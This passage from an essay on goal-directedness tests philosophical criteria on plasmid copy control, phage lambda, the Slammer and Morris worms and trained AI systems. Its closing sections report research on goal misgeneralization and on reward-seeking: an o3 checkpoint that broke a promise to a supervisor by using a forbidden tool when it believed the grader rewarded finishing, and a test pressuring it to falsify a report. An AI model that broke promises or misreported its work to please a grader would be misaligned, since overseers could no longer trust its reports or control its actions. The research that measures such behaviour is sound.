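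An agent's behavior in the old environment constrains its possible preferences in the new one even less if the agent is maximizing something other than what observers measure. If the two quantities are unrelated, the behavior places no limit on those preferences, though observers can still draw some conclusions when the quantities usually agree.

These theorems concern what observers can infer, and they leave open that the agent has a definite world model. An agent with the first model would treat patients on the second drug differently from an agent with the second model, so doctors could find out which model an agent has by testing it on such patients, preferably simulated ones. The theorems are a bigger problem for the view that a system's beliefs and goals are only whatever best summarizes its past behavior. On that view, it is indefinite which model the agent has until it encounters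 the new patients.

### Descriptions that survive a change

A realist, who thinks that systems have goals whether or not anyone describes them that way, can therefore accept that many goals fit the same past behavior. Some of those goals will stop fitting when we intervene by changing something and seeing how the system responds. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that even a broken thermostat can seem to have the goal of setting a room to 20 degrees if its constant output happens to keep the room at that temperature. But if someone opens a window in winter, a working thermostat will turn the heating up and the broken one will not. The working thermostat has a connection between its sensor and its switch that the broken one lacks, and this physical difference explains why the goal still fits only the working one.

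Experimenters use the same method on animals. Okasha describes a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and is then conditioned to stop valuing the food. Until the conditioning, we would expect the same behavior whether the rat was pressing out of habit or to get the food. If it keeps pressing afterward, the pressing is only a habit, but if it stops, it was pressing to get the food.

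An agent's reward function gives each state a value for the agent, and behavior in a single environment generally fits infinitely many such functions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an experimenter who can choose how actions lead from one state to another needs only a fairly small number of environments to identify the function as fully as behavior allows. Only the zero point and unit of the reward scale remain undetermined. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same behavior in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so there is no real difference between them for an experiment to find. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a related result for agents that also value some randomness in their choices.

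Both results assume that the system has a reward function and acts optimally on it, so they help identify a system's goal but not determine whether it has one. A reward function that values every state equally fits any behavior, so no experiment can exclude it.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test for whether a system is an agent: whether it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block it, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

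Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent under this test, because if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would go on switching the cooler on in the cold. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Ashby's ultrastable heater should pass by itself, since it searches for new connections when the old ones make things worse. A torpedo with a reversed rudder would fail, although it corrects its course when its rudder works.

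Abel and colleagues reply that such tests also depend on the observer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model. Abel and colleagues argue more generally that someone has to decide where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. They call these decisions a reference frame and conclude that agency exists only relative to one. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of a perspective and not of the system.

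That objection overlooks that relative properties can be objective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometers an hour relative to the track, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. But physicists have exact rules for converting one speed into the other, while Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically. Without such a definition, it is hard to tell a harmless choice of boundary from one that determines in advance which systems have goals.

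Okasha thinks that goal-directedness can be objective only if goal-directed processes share something in their internal mechanisms. He suggests that the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. This requirement seems stronger than a realist needs. A pendulum clock and a digital watch both really keep time, and the mechanism of each explains why, even though the two mechanisms are very different. Likewise, different physical facts could explain why the thermostat responds to an open window and why the rat stops pressing the lever.

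But physical facts do not settle which test we should use. The torpedo would turn if the ship turned, and it would not rewire itself if someone reversed its rudder. Both are true whatever anyone thinks of the torpedo. A captain trying to escape will care that it would follow the ship, and an engineer who wants to know whether it could cope with damage will care that it would not rewire itself.

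## Which criteria do genes, plasmids, viruses and computer worms meet?

With replicators, it is often unclear what is supposed to have the goal. The biologist Robert Trivers wrote of a virus that "it acts as if it is trying to achieve some purpose", which the Nature Institute quotes in a chapter arguing that organisms really are purposive. But "it" could be a single virus particle, the infected cell, or the whole line of descent. A particle only drifts, an infected cell is full of chemical regulation, and a lineage changes over many generations, so the same test can give a different answer for each.

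### A gene on its own

By the 1943 classification, a gene, which is a stretch of DNA, does not behave actively, because it supplies none of the energy for its own copying. DNA in a test tube is not copied until someone adds enzymes and the building blocks of new DNA. In a living cell, the cell provides both. A gene is therefore passive while it is copied, like a thrown stone in flight. Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed in 1950 that passive behavior can be purposeful, but their compass needle swings back when someone turns it, and a gene does nothing comparable. When biologists call genes selfish, they mean that genes that promote their own copying become common.

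Mayr's definition also excludes the gene, but for a different reason. It applies to processes guided by a program, and a gene is part of a program rather than a process. A swallow's genes help to explain its flight south, but the goal-directed process is the flight.

A gene on its own also fails Nagel's test, and so fails all three, even if the cell around it passes them. Nagel's analysis looks more promising than the other two because cells repair damaged DNA. If G is the state in which a gene has its usual sequence, damage ends G and repair restores it. But the cell's repair enzymes do the compensating, so the system that meets Nagel's definition is the cell. Without those enzymes, damaged DNA in a test tube stays damaged. The Nature Institute makes a related point about a dog that has just died. Its cells contain virtually the same molecules as a moment earlier, yet no biologist would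 still speak of gene regulation.

### How a plasmid limits its own copies

A plasmid is a small circle of DNA that a bacterium carries in addition to its chromosome. Plasmids depend on the cell's enzymes for copying, as genes do, but many also encode molecules that control how often copying happens. Biologists understand this control particularly well in ColE1, an *Escherichia coli* plasmid, and its relatives. Klumpp (2011), in *Growth-Rate Dependence Reveals Design Principles of Plasmid Copy Number Control*, used measurements from several laboratories to work out how strong the control is.

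Copying starts when the cell transcribes part of the plasmid into a molecule called RNA II. If RNA II matures into a primer, a starting piece on which enzymes can build new DNA, the plasmid replicates. The plasmid also encodes an inhibitor, RNA I, which can bind to RNA II while it is forming and keep it from maturing. Every copy of the plasmid produces RNA I, so the more copies a cell has, the more inhibitor it contains and the less often each copy replicates. The cell's growth also dilutes the plasmids, so an excess disappears if they replicate more slowly than the cell grows.

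The inhibitor, RNA I, works well as a signal because it breaks down quickly. At the breakdown rate Klumpp used, half of it is gone in about 33 seconds, while the cell takes at least 24 minutes to double. Some laboratories have measured a half-life of about two minutes, which is still short. The amount of RNA I therefore depends almost entirely on the current number of plasmids. A longer-lived inhibitor would go on suppressing replication after that number had fallen, and this kind of delay makes a badly damped machine overshoot.

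Klumpp estimated that only about 1 percent of RNA II molecules lead to replication. He fitted this probability, *R*, with the formula

*R* = 1 / (1 + *s*/(*n* *s*₀))^*n*,

where *s* is the concentration of RNA I, *s*₀ is the scale on which inhibition takes effect, and *n* measures how steeply *R* falls. The best fit was *n* ≈ 2.5. When *R* is this low, doubling the inhibitor divides *R* by nearly 2^2.5, or about 5.7. If a cell happens to inherit twice the usual concentration of plasmids, each one then replicates about a fifth as often as usual, and growth soon dilutes the excess.

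Plasmids that lack a helper protein called Rom gave *n* ≈ 1.4, so doubling the inhibitor would cut replication only to about 40 percent. Klumpp had data for too few growth rates to settle the exact form of the curve, but Rom does seem to make the control more sensitive. Rom also lowers the number of plasmids. In Klumpp's data, plasmids without Rom were 1.4 to 3.2 times as numerous, and *Optimization of an E. coli L-rhamnose-inducible expression vector* gives a fivefold increase.

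### What level does the plasmid hold?

Klumpp's figures for pBR322, a laboratory plasmid with ColE1-type control, show how the level depends on how fast the bacteria grow.

| Time for the cells to double | Plasmids per cell | Plasmid concentration (micromolar) | RNA I molecules per plasmid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 39 | 0.24 | 6.4 |
| 60 minutes | 41 | 0.14 | 9.0 |
| 40 minutes | 46 | 0.095 | 10.9 |
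| 30 minutes | 51 | 0.071 | 11.6 |
| 24 minutes | 55 | 0.057 | 10.7 |

The inhibitor responds to the concentration of plasmids rather than their number per cell, so the goal state is not a count of about 45 per cell. That count changes little because concentration falls fourfold while cell volume increases sixfold, and the two changes almost cancel. In another study that Klumpp discusses, RNA I lasted longer in fast-growing cells, and the number of plasmids per cell fell as growth sped up. The feedback therefore holds concentration at a level that depends partly on conditions.

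This level results from how fast the cell makes the two RNAs, how fast RNA I breaks down and how fast the cell grows. No part of the plasmid stores it the way a dial stores 20 degrees. Mutations can shift it. *A High-Resolution View of Adaptive Event Dynamics in a Plasmid* notes that *E. coli* plasmids with certain changes in the region that encodes RNA I have higher copy numbers. A mutant plasmid may then regulate itself around the new level, so Nahas's complaint about Mayr's genetic program, that the goal changes when the mechanism does, applies here too.

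Plasmid copy number varies much more between individual cells than the averages suggest. For *Single-cell measurement of plasmid copy number and promoter activity* (2021), Shao, Rammohan and colleagues labeled plasmids with a fluorescent protein and counted them in single living bacteria. Cells whose plasmids had ColE1's starting point for replication contained 18 copies on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and about 1 percent contained none. They then simulated cells that divided their plasmids unevenly between daughter cells and replicated them with feedback. The simulated cells reached roughly the observed spread from very different starting distributions. This supports plasticity, although a simulation is weaker evidence than disturbing real cells and watching them recover. The system cannot compensate in a cell with no plasmids, because there is nothing to copy.

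Plasmid copy-number control is the clearest case of negative feedback in a replicator without a mind. The copies produce a signal that restrains further copying, and nobody built the mechanism or chose its setting. But a single plasmid does not have a copy number, so the system with the goal is the whole population of plasmids in one cell. That population gets its energy from the cell, so only the plasmids and the cell together are active in the 1943 sense. The case also fits the engineer's idea of feedback better than the 1943 paper's definition of a goal, because the signals come from the plasmids themselves rather than from a separate object that the system is pursuing, as in the 1943 paper.

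The plasmid meets Mayr's criterion about as well as any organism does. Its DNA is coded information that exists before the copying and guides the copying toward a certain level. That level is "foreseen" only in the sense that it follows from the instructions and the state of the cell.

Other plasmids achieve the same result with different chemistry. *Plasmid copy number as a modulator in bacterial pathogenesis and antibiotic resistance* describes plasmids with short repeated sequences that bind a protein needed to start replication. As the number of copies increases, their repeats tie up the protein and replication slows. Nagel's analysis puts both kinds of plasmid in one class because it classifies systems by how their parts are organized, not by what they are made of.

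### Is the inhibitor independent of the plasmids?

The plasmid seems to fail Nagel's requirement that the controlling variables be independent. Klumpp calls its inhibitor, RNA I, an "almost instantaneous measure" of plasmid concentration, so someone who knows how many plasmids a cell has can work out roughly how much inhibitor it contains. This is a real example of Woodfield's objection that good control makes the two variables move together.

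Nagel answered that such a link comes from how the system is put together, and an experiment supports him. In *A plasmid system with tunable copy number*, Rouches, Xu and colleagues (2022) gave the plasmid pUC19 a second copy of the inhibitor's gene, which they could switch on by adding a chemical to the bacteria's food. Cells had about 270 plasmids for every copy of their own genome with the extra gene off, and about 30 with it fully on. The amount of inhibitor for a given number of plasmids therefore depends on the plasmid's construction and on what the experimenters add. Klumpp's figures also support this, since the number of RNA I molecules per plasmid nearly doubles between slow and fast growth.

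The plasmid therefore meets the condition in the sense Nagel intended. The marble in the bowl does too, but plasmids must also keep replicating, because otherwise cell growth would dilute them until most cells had none.

### Phage lambda and its two programs

Phage lambda is a virus that infects *E. coli*. Outside a cell, the particle is passive in the sense defined in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), and it has no state it acts to preserve. It does contain a program, but Mayr also required a process, so the unattached particle fails his criterion, as his example of a torpedo in storage does.

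After lambda's DNA enters a cell, the infection usually follows one of two paths. *Incremental and unifying modelling formalism for biological interaction networks* describes the lytic path, in which the cell makes about a hundred new viruses in about 45 minutes and is destroyed. On the lysogenic path, the viral DNA joins the bacterium's chromosome, the genes for the lytic path stay off, and the cell copies the viral DNA with its own each time it divides.

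Two proteins encoded by the virus, CI and Cro, determine which path the infection takes. *Waddington's Landscapes in the Bacterial World* compares the process to a race: the infected cell starts by making both proteins, and whichever first occupies certain sites on the viral DNA stops production of the other. The cell bursts if Cro is first, and the viral DNA integrates into the cell's chromosome if CI is first.

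The state of the host affects the race through another viral protein, CII, which the cell needs in order to start making CI. Well-fed bacteria contain plenty of enzymes that destroy CII, so the infection tends to be lytic. Starving bacteria contain less of these enzymes, so CII survives, CI builds up, and the infection tends to become lysogenic. *DNA as a Double-Coding Device for Information Conversion and Organization* suggests that this arrangement might be useful because a starving cell cannot supply what the virus needs for efficient lytic growth. The number of viruses that infect the same cell also matters, according to *Comparative analysis of multiple inducible phages from Mannheimia haemolytica*.

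Once the viral DNA is established in the cell, CI keeps the lytic genes off and regulates its own production. *An Unusual Phage Repressor Encoded by Mycobacteriophage BPs* explains that CI activates its own gene at moderate concentrations and represses that gene at high concentrations. The positive feedback keeps production going, and the negative feedback stops CI from accumulating. *A Complex Genetic Switch Involving Overlapping Divergent Promoters and DNA Looping* reports that lambda can remain in this state for many generations. The state ends when the cell's emergency response to DNA damage triggers the lytic path.

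The infected cell therefore contains a system that holds CI within a range. This system meets Nagel's independence condition because the same concentration of CI can occur with different rates of CI production. Early in an infection, the cell makes CI from a different starting point on the viral DNA, which requires CII and does not depend on how much CI is present.

When people say that a virus is trying to spread, they mean a much larger goal than keeping one protein within a range. There is some reason to attribute that larger goal to the infected cell as well. Both paths lead to more lambda. The lytic path yields about a hundred copies at once, while on the lysogenic path seven rounds of division turn one infected cell into 128, if they all survive. The path depends on the condition of the host, which resembles what Sommerhoff called directive correlation, such as the match between a chicken's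 beak and the grain. The response to DNA damage looks a little like persistence, because viral DNA that stayed in a dying cell would be lost.

But the infected cell does not respond to how well lambda is spreading. If it bursts where there are no other bacteria, nothing compensates for the lost viruses. The switch is more like a snake's strike than a cat's chase, since conditions at the start set its course and no later signal about success corrects it. The switch is also unreliable, because researchers cannot predict how an individual infection will turn out.

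Mayr's criterion suits lambda best. Before the infection begins, lambda's DNA already contains instructions for two sequences of events, and conditions in the cell determine which one occurs. The infected cell carries out these instructions, so it qualifies as teleonomic, but the virus particle does not. By Nagel's criterion, the infected cell is directed at a steady level of CI, but the case that it is directed at the spread of lambda is weak.

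### Slammer, a worm that corrected nothing

A computer worm is a program that runs by itself and sends working copies of itself to other machines. On 25 January 2003, a worm named Slammer infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues recorded about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher. Their *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that the number doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The number of machines infected by an earlier worm, Code Red, had taken 37 minutes to double.

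Each machine infected with Slammer sent copies of the worm to randomly chosen addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. It did this whether or not an address had a vulnerable machine, and whether or not that machine was already infected. Slammer's author had made mistakes in the code that chose addresses, so any one copy could reach only part of the internet. The worm could not detect this. It reached almost everywhere because different copies started from different numbers and covered different addresses. The worm kept sending copies in the same way after network operators began blocking its traffic.

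A machine infected with Slammer is active in the 1943 sense, at least if we count the electricity it draws as its own. But unlike the plasmid, a running copy of Slammer clearly fails the feedback test, because no signal from a target ever alters what it sends. It also lacks persistence in Nagel's sense, since it doesn't adjust when something blocks it. The Nature Institute cites another sign of purposive activity, given by the psychologist William McDougall in 1929, that the activity stops once it reaches its goal, but Slammer kept scanning after it had infected nearly every machine it could.

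### The Morris worm and its leaky check

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on 2 November 1988 that spread to thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. He wanted it to go unnoticed, so he made it check each machine for existing copies, because several copies would slow the machine down and draw attention.

Accounts of the check differ. The appeals court decision upholding Morris's conviction, *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), states that the worm queried each computer for an existing copy. It copied itself onto the machine if the reply was no, but only every seventh time if the reply was yes. Morris added this exception in case other programmers protected their machines by making them falsely reply yes. Spafford's technical study *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) reports instead that when two copies on a machine detected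 each other, a random choice determined which would later quit. One copy in seven never checked and so became "immortal".

On either account, the check could slow the build-up of copies but not stop it, because each new copy of the worm had a one in seven chance of staying, however many were already running. For every 70 more copies that reached an infected machine, about ten would stay. In a cell, by contrast, each extra plasmid makes further replication less likely, so the number of plasmids levels off.

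Morris relied on people shutting down their computers every week or two, which would remove the worm. His rule would have let in one or two extra copies between shutdowns if only one copy a day had tried to infect each machine, but attempts were far more frequent. Spafford records that a machine at the University of Utah was overwhelmed within about an hour. Its load, a measure of how many processes are waiting to run, reached 100, compared with a normal load below 10.

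The check also worked worst on overloaded machines, where it was most needed. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, found that on a slow machine the copies could time out while exchanging messages and then continue as if they were alone. Every surplus copy slowed the machine further and made the next check more likely to fail, so a mechanism meant as negative feedback became part of a positive feedback loop. Machines with several copies also spread the worm faster.

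The Morris worm had real feedback for regulating its own numbers, but it worked only within narrow limits. The worm did better at reaching other machines. A running copy kept a list of possible targets and tried more than one way to get into each. Once an attempt succeeded, it marked the machine as infected and stopped trying. It could reach the same result by different routes, respond to failure and stop when it succeeded, and no law of nature connects the failure of one attempt with the start of another. By Nagel's conditions, a copy of the Morris worm was therefore directed at infecting particular machines, unlike a copy of Slammer.

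The experts who analyzed the worm also disagreed about what to call it, partly because they disagreed about units. Eichin and Rochlis considered whether its host was the network, the computer, the program or the running process. They settled on the process and called it a virus. Spafford called it a worm because it could run independently, and he thought the comparison with biological viruses required too much knowledge of biology to be useful. The choice of unit matters more here than the name. The copies on one machine limited their number, though poorly, and each copy pursued other machines, but the thousands of copies across the internet did not regulate anything together.

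### Does a worm have a goal or only carry its author's?

Worms should easily meet Mayr's criterion, since they clearly contain programs. In the passages Junger reproduces, Mayr compares an organism's purposive action to that of a computer programmed "to respond appropriately to various inputs". The Morris worm responded to inputs, though not always appropriately. Slammer hardly responded to any, which supports Nagel's point that a program is not enough to make a process goal-directed.

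A program can also serve purposes that have no effect on how it runs. The Second Circuit wrote that "the goal of this program" was to demonstrate the weakness of security on computer networks, but that was Morris's goal. The worm did not check whether anyone had learned about the weaknesses, so it would have run the same way if everybody had already known about them. Morris also wanted few copies on each machine, and for this the worm did contain a mechanism that limited duplicates, though it worked poorly.

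The worm kept infecting machines after Morris, who wrote it, wanted it to stop. When he realized how fast it was spreading, he and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

A program's code does not always reveal what its author wanted. The Morris worm contained code to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley about once every 15 infections, but a mistake prevented it from doing so. Spafford could not tell whether Morris had meant to monitor the worm's progress or to throw suspicion on people at Berkeley, and the code fits both explanations.

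A worm can therefore have a goal in the same sense as a torpedo, when its mechanism works toward a particular result. Purposes such as demonstrating a weakness or casting suspicion on somebody are still those of the worm's author.

### Spread and pursuit

On a graph, Slammer's spread looks as if something regulated it. The number of infected machines rises steeply, then slows and levels off. Moore and colleagues compare this with logistic growth, in which the infected fraction *i* of vulnerable machines changes at the rate

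d*i*/d*t* = *K* *i* (1 − *i*).

When *i* is close to 0, the number of infected machines grows exponentially, and a doubling time of 8.5 seconds makes *K* about 0.08 per second. When *i* is 0.9, nine out of ten copies that reach a vulnerable machine reach one that is already infected. At its initial growth rate, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds. It took longer because fewer uninfected machines remained and its copies were competing for network bandwidth.

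An attractor alone doesn't show that the worm was directed at a level of 75,000 infected machines, because that level depends on the supply of hosts. If owners removed the worm from 10,000 machines without fixing the weakness, it would soon infect them again and the total would return to 75,000. But if another 25,000 vulnerable machines joined the network, the total would rise to 100,000 and stay there.

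An inhibitor normally keeps a plasmid at a few dozen copies per cell, far fewer than its host can hold. Rouches and colleagues produced versions of ColE1-type plasmids with anywhere from 1 to 800 copies per cell. In the model they use, the copy number depends heavily on how fast the cell makes RNA II relative to the inhibitor, RNA I. The natural ratio is about 0.33. As it approaches 1, the inhibitor can no longer keep up and the model predicts runaway replication.

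Nagel's independence condition could not exclude the marble, but it helps here. An epidemic slows down because fewer hosts remain. If 60,000 of 75,000 vulnerable machines are infected, exactly 15,000 must be left at that moment. The number left seems to compensate, but it is only another way of stating the number infected, which is the confusion Nagel wanted to rule out in 1961. RNA I, by contrast, is a different molecule from the plasmid, and experimenters can add more of it. If people repair machines during the outbreak, the infected and the vulnerable no longer add up to a fixed total. But each repair permanently lowers the final level of infection, and the worm does nothing to make up the loss.

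Crowding can also count as regulation under Taylor's version of negative feedback, because that version does not mention a goal. After about three minutes, Slammer's copies had filled so much of the network that their total scanning rate stopped rising. By Taylor's version, Slammer was controlling itself, although it would have scanned faster on any network that could carry more traffic.

Selection can also look like correction. Rouches and colleagues grew bacteria in an antibiotic that kills cells without the plasmid, which carries a resistance gene. When they reduced plasmid replication far enough, cells lost the plasmid, and nearly all of those observed died within 1,500 minutes. If replication had been slightly faster and some cells had survived, an observer who examined only the survivors would have found plasmids in every one. The observer might have concluded that cells had corrected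 a shortage, when in fact the cells without plasmids had died.

Some plasmids cause this kind of selection themselves. They encode a long-lasting toxin and an antidote that breaks down quickly, so a cell that loses the plasmid soon runs out of antidote and dies. This raises the proportion of cells that carry the plasmid but does not restore it to cells that have lost it. When Shao and colleagues added such a system to their plasmids, the distribution of copy numbers stayed the same.

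Selection among variants is harder to classify, because it can return a population to an earlier state. A mutant plasmid that escapes the inhibitor would outcopy the original within each cell. But every extra copy slows the cell's growth, by about 0.063 percent in measurements by Rouches and colleagues, so cells full of mutants would multiply more slowly than their neighbors. The population might settle at some intermediate copy number and return to it after a disturbance. McShea would count this as goal-directed, and it does show a kind of plasticity and persistence.

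Even so, calling the intermediate number a target would be misleading. If richer food made extra plasmids less of a burden, selection would favor a higher number, and nothing would return the population to the old one. A thermostat, by contrast, keeps its setting when the weather changes. The plasmid's own regulation is less steady than a thermostat, since the level it maintains shifts with the growth rate, but it corrects a deviation within a few cell divisions, without any change in the DNA or the replacement of one variant by another. Mayr's claim that evolution is not teleonomic fits this case, as does his complaint that Monod's "project" ran together what selection has favored and what an organism is doing now. Rouches and colleagues think that plasmids evolved copy control because too few copies risk loss and too many burden the host. Those disadvantages explain why the plasmid has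 an inhibitor, but it is the inhibitor, RNA I, that in effect measures how many copies a particular cell contains.

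## Which criteria do trained AI systems meet?

As with viruses, which criteria a trained AI meets depends on what we count as the system. The training process adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The finished network turns one input into one output. An agent runs the finished network repeatedly, and each new input includes the results of the agent's previous actions. People call all three "the AI", but they meet different criteria.

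### Training corrects errors

Engineers usually start with random weights and a formula, called the loss, that measures how bad the network's outputs are. A training program runs the network on examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, which it multiplies by its input, and should output 10 when the input is 1. If the error is 10 − *w* and the loss is its square, the training program adds 2*r*(10 − *w*) to the weight at each step, where *r* is the learning rate. Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − 2*r*, just as in a machine that removes a fraction *k* = 2*r* of its error at every step. With *r* = 0.25 and a starting weight of 0, the weight becomes 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. With *r* = 1.1, the weight overshoots its target by more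 each time, as a badly damped torpedo does.

Reinforcement learning, which engineers use for game-playing programs and for much of the training of language models, clearly meets the feedback criterion. The network tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training program makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Many versions also train a "critic" to estimate how much reward to expect, and strengthen the actions that do better than the estimate. The signal is then the gap between the actual and the expected reward. There may be no correct output to compare with, and nobody has to know the best possible behavior in advance, so the process has a direction but not always a definite goal state.

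Mayr's definition fits training better than it fits evolution because training, unlike natural selection, follows a literal program, and engineers write down the measure of success before it starts. Training also fits Nagel's conditions well. It can reach a similarly low loss from many different random starting weights, and if someone scrambled a few weights halfway through, later steps would normally bring the loss down again. The errors and the corrections are independent in Nagel's sense because only the training program connects them.

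Training is therefore directed at finding weights that score well. This does not show that the resulting network is directed at anything, just as natural selection for reproduction does not show what a bacterium is doing when it swims.

### A single pass through the network

A network's weights normally stay the same after training. A network that labels photographs receives a picture, performs its calculations and outputs "cat". Until it finishes, it receives no signal from the cat or from anyone who knows the right answer. In this respect the process resembles a snake's strike. The network's labels match the pictures across a wide range of cases, which is the kind of match Sommerhoff called directive correlation. But the network does not return to any state after a disturbance, so Nagel's analysis barely applies.

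The weights of a trained network look like a program in Mayr's sense, because they are prearranged information that exists before a forward pass and controls it. Mayr allowed that a program could be learned, so weights produced by training can qualify. But he also required that a program lead to an end point "foreseen" in it. Every forward pass ends with an output, but Mayr did not count simply coming to an end, as a rainstorm does, as reaching a goal. A chess network's weights turn a position into a move, but they contain no explicit label for checkmate.

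A language model writes a sentence over many passes. Each pass gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A later pass can therefore respond to a mistake in what the model has already written, but this feedback loop runs only through the model's own text.

### An agent acts and reads the result

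When a language model works as a coding agent, its loop runs through its surroundings. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the output, such as an error message, becomes part of the model's next input. This loop of model, software and files contains feedback, although no single pass through the model does. If the task is to make a set of tests pass, each failed test is a signal that changes what the agent does next.

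Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, applies the 1943 account to such agents and finds the same gap that Mayr found. Feedback explains how a system regulates its behavior once it has a target, but not how one of several possible targets becomes active. Ferreira imagines a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from its user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user has not moved for hours. The signals alone do not determine which the assistant should raise first. In most current agents, a request, a schedule or some other outside event starts the behavior. That limits their initiative, but it does not show that they lack goals once started, because a torpedo also needs someone to launch it before it can pursue its target.

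For an agent built on a language model, the obvious place to look for Mayr's foreseen end point is the prompt, the text that sets its task. A prompt such as "Make the failing tests pass" is coded information that exists before the work begins, and because it names the end point, it fits Mayr's definition better than DNA does. The weights and the prompt together resemble what Mayr called an open program, which takes in further information after it is formed. But the agent works toward the end named in the prompt only if its weights make it do so, and a game-playing network may have no prompt. To find out what either system is directed at, we have to disturb it and see what it does.

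### The coin at the end of the level

In a well-known early experiment, a disturbance revealed a different goal from the one engineers had used in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, beside a wall.

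The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the right-hand end. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, suggests that the coin mattered little. A trained agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a simple program that moved right and jumped or ducked at random got it by chance in 55.50 percent.

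During training, getting the coin and going right required the same moves, so reward could not distinguish between the two goals. To learn more about the agent's goal, Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable. If the agent was aiming for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. It reached the permeable wall 114 times and went through every time. The critic that had guided its training gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, so the agent and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

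The same thing happened in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it collected far more than it could use and only then opened the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying.

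The CoinRun agent's goal differs depending on whether it is identified by Nagel's analysis or by the agent's history of rewards. The agent took different routes through new levels and compensated for obstacles so that it kept moving right, which is its goal on Nagel's analysis. But it moved right because doing so had led to coins. By Wright's formula, the *function* of the tendency to move right is to get coins, while the *goal* of the behavior is to be farther right. Wright's plankton example shows the same difference between function and goal. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to people, who tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have.

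"Farther right" is an odd goal because it names a direction instead of an end state. The 1943 definition requires a final condition, and an agent that runs through the wall has none. But a bacterium climbing a chemical gradient has much the same kind of goal, and few people would conclude from this that it has no goal.

The agent went after the coin much more often when only 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level and could then find them anywhere. The reward was the same in all these experiments, so what a network learns to pursue depends on both the reward and the situations in which the network receives it.

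### What a language model takes its grader to want

Moving the coin works because everyone can see where the coin is, but the corresponding test for a language model is harder. In much of the model's training, an automatic grader scores its answers, and the grader's approval almost always matches what the developers want. In those cases, a model that pursues approval gives the same answers as one that does what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, give the details in a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

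The researchers further trained the model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that treated a claim about what graders like as fact. They didn't just put the claim in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. In one copy's training documents, graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy's documents reversed the two styles. A typical choice was between two equally correct ways of building a list in Python. The measure of reward-seeking is how much more often the first copy uses the style its graders supposedly reward than the second copy uses that same style.

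The documents had to describe a conflict between what the grader wanted and what someone else wanted, because without one, a model that follows the grader may only be guessing what its users want. In earlier trials, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader, on average, across 14 coding tests. When the documents set users, leadership and European law against one another, the results changed much less across checkpoints, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

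In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
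| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and usually broke it otherwise. Its behavior reversed while its agreement with the grader stayed about the same. This is a kind of plasticity, because the model reached the same end by opposite means. The experiment resembles Dickinson's test on rats, which also changed something inside the animal without changing the lever. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

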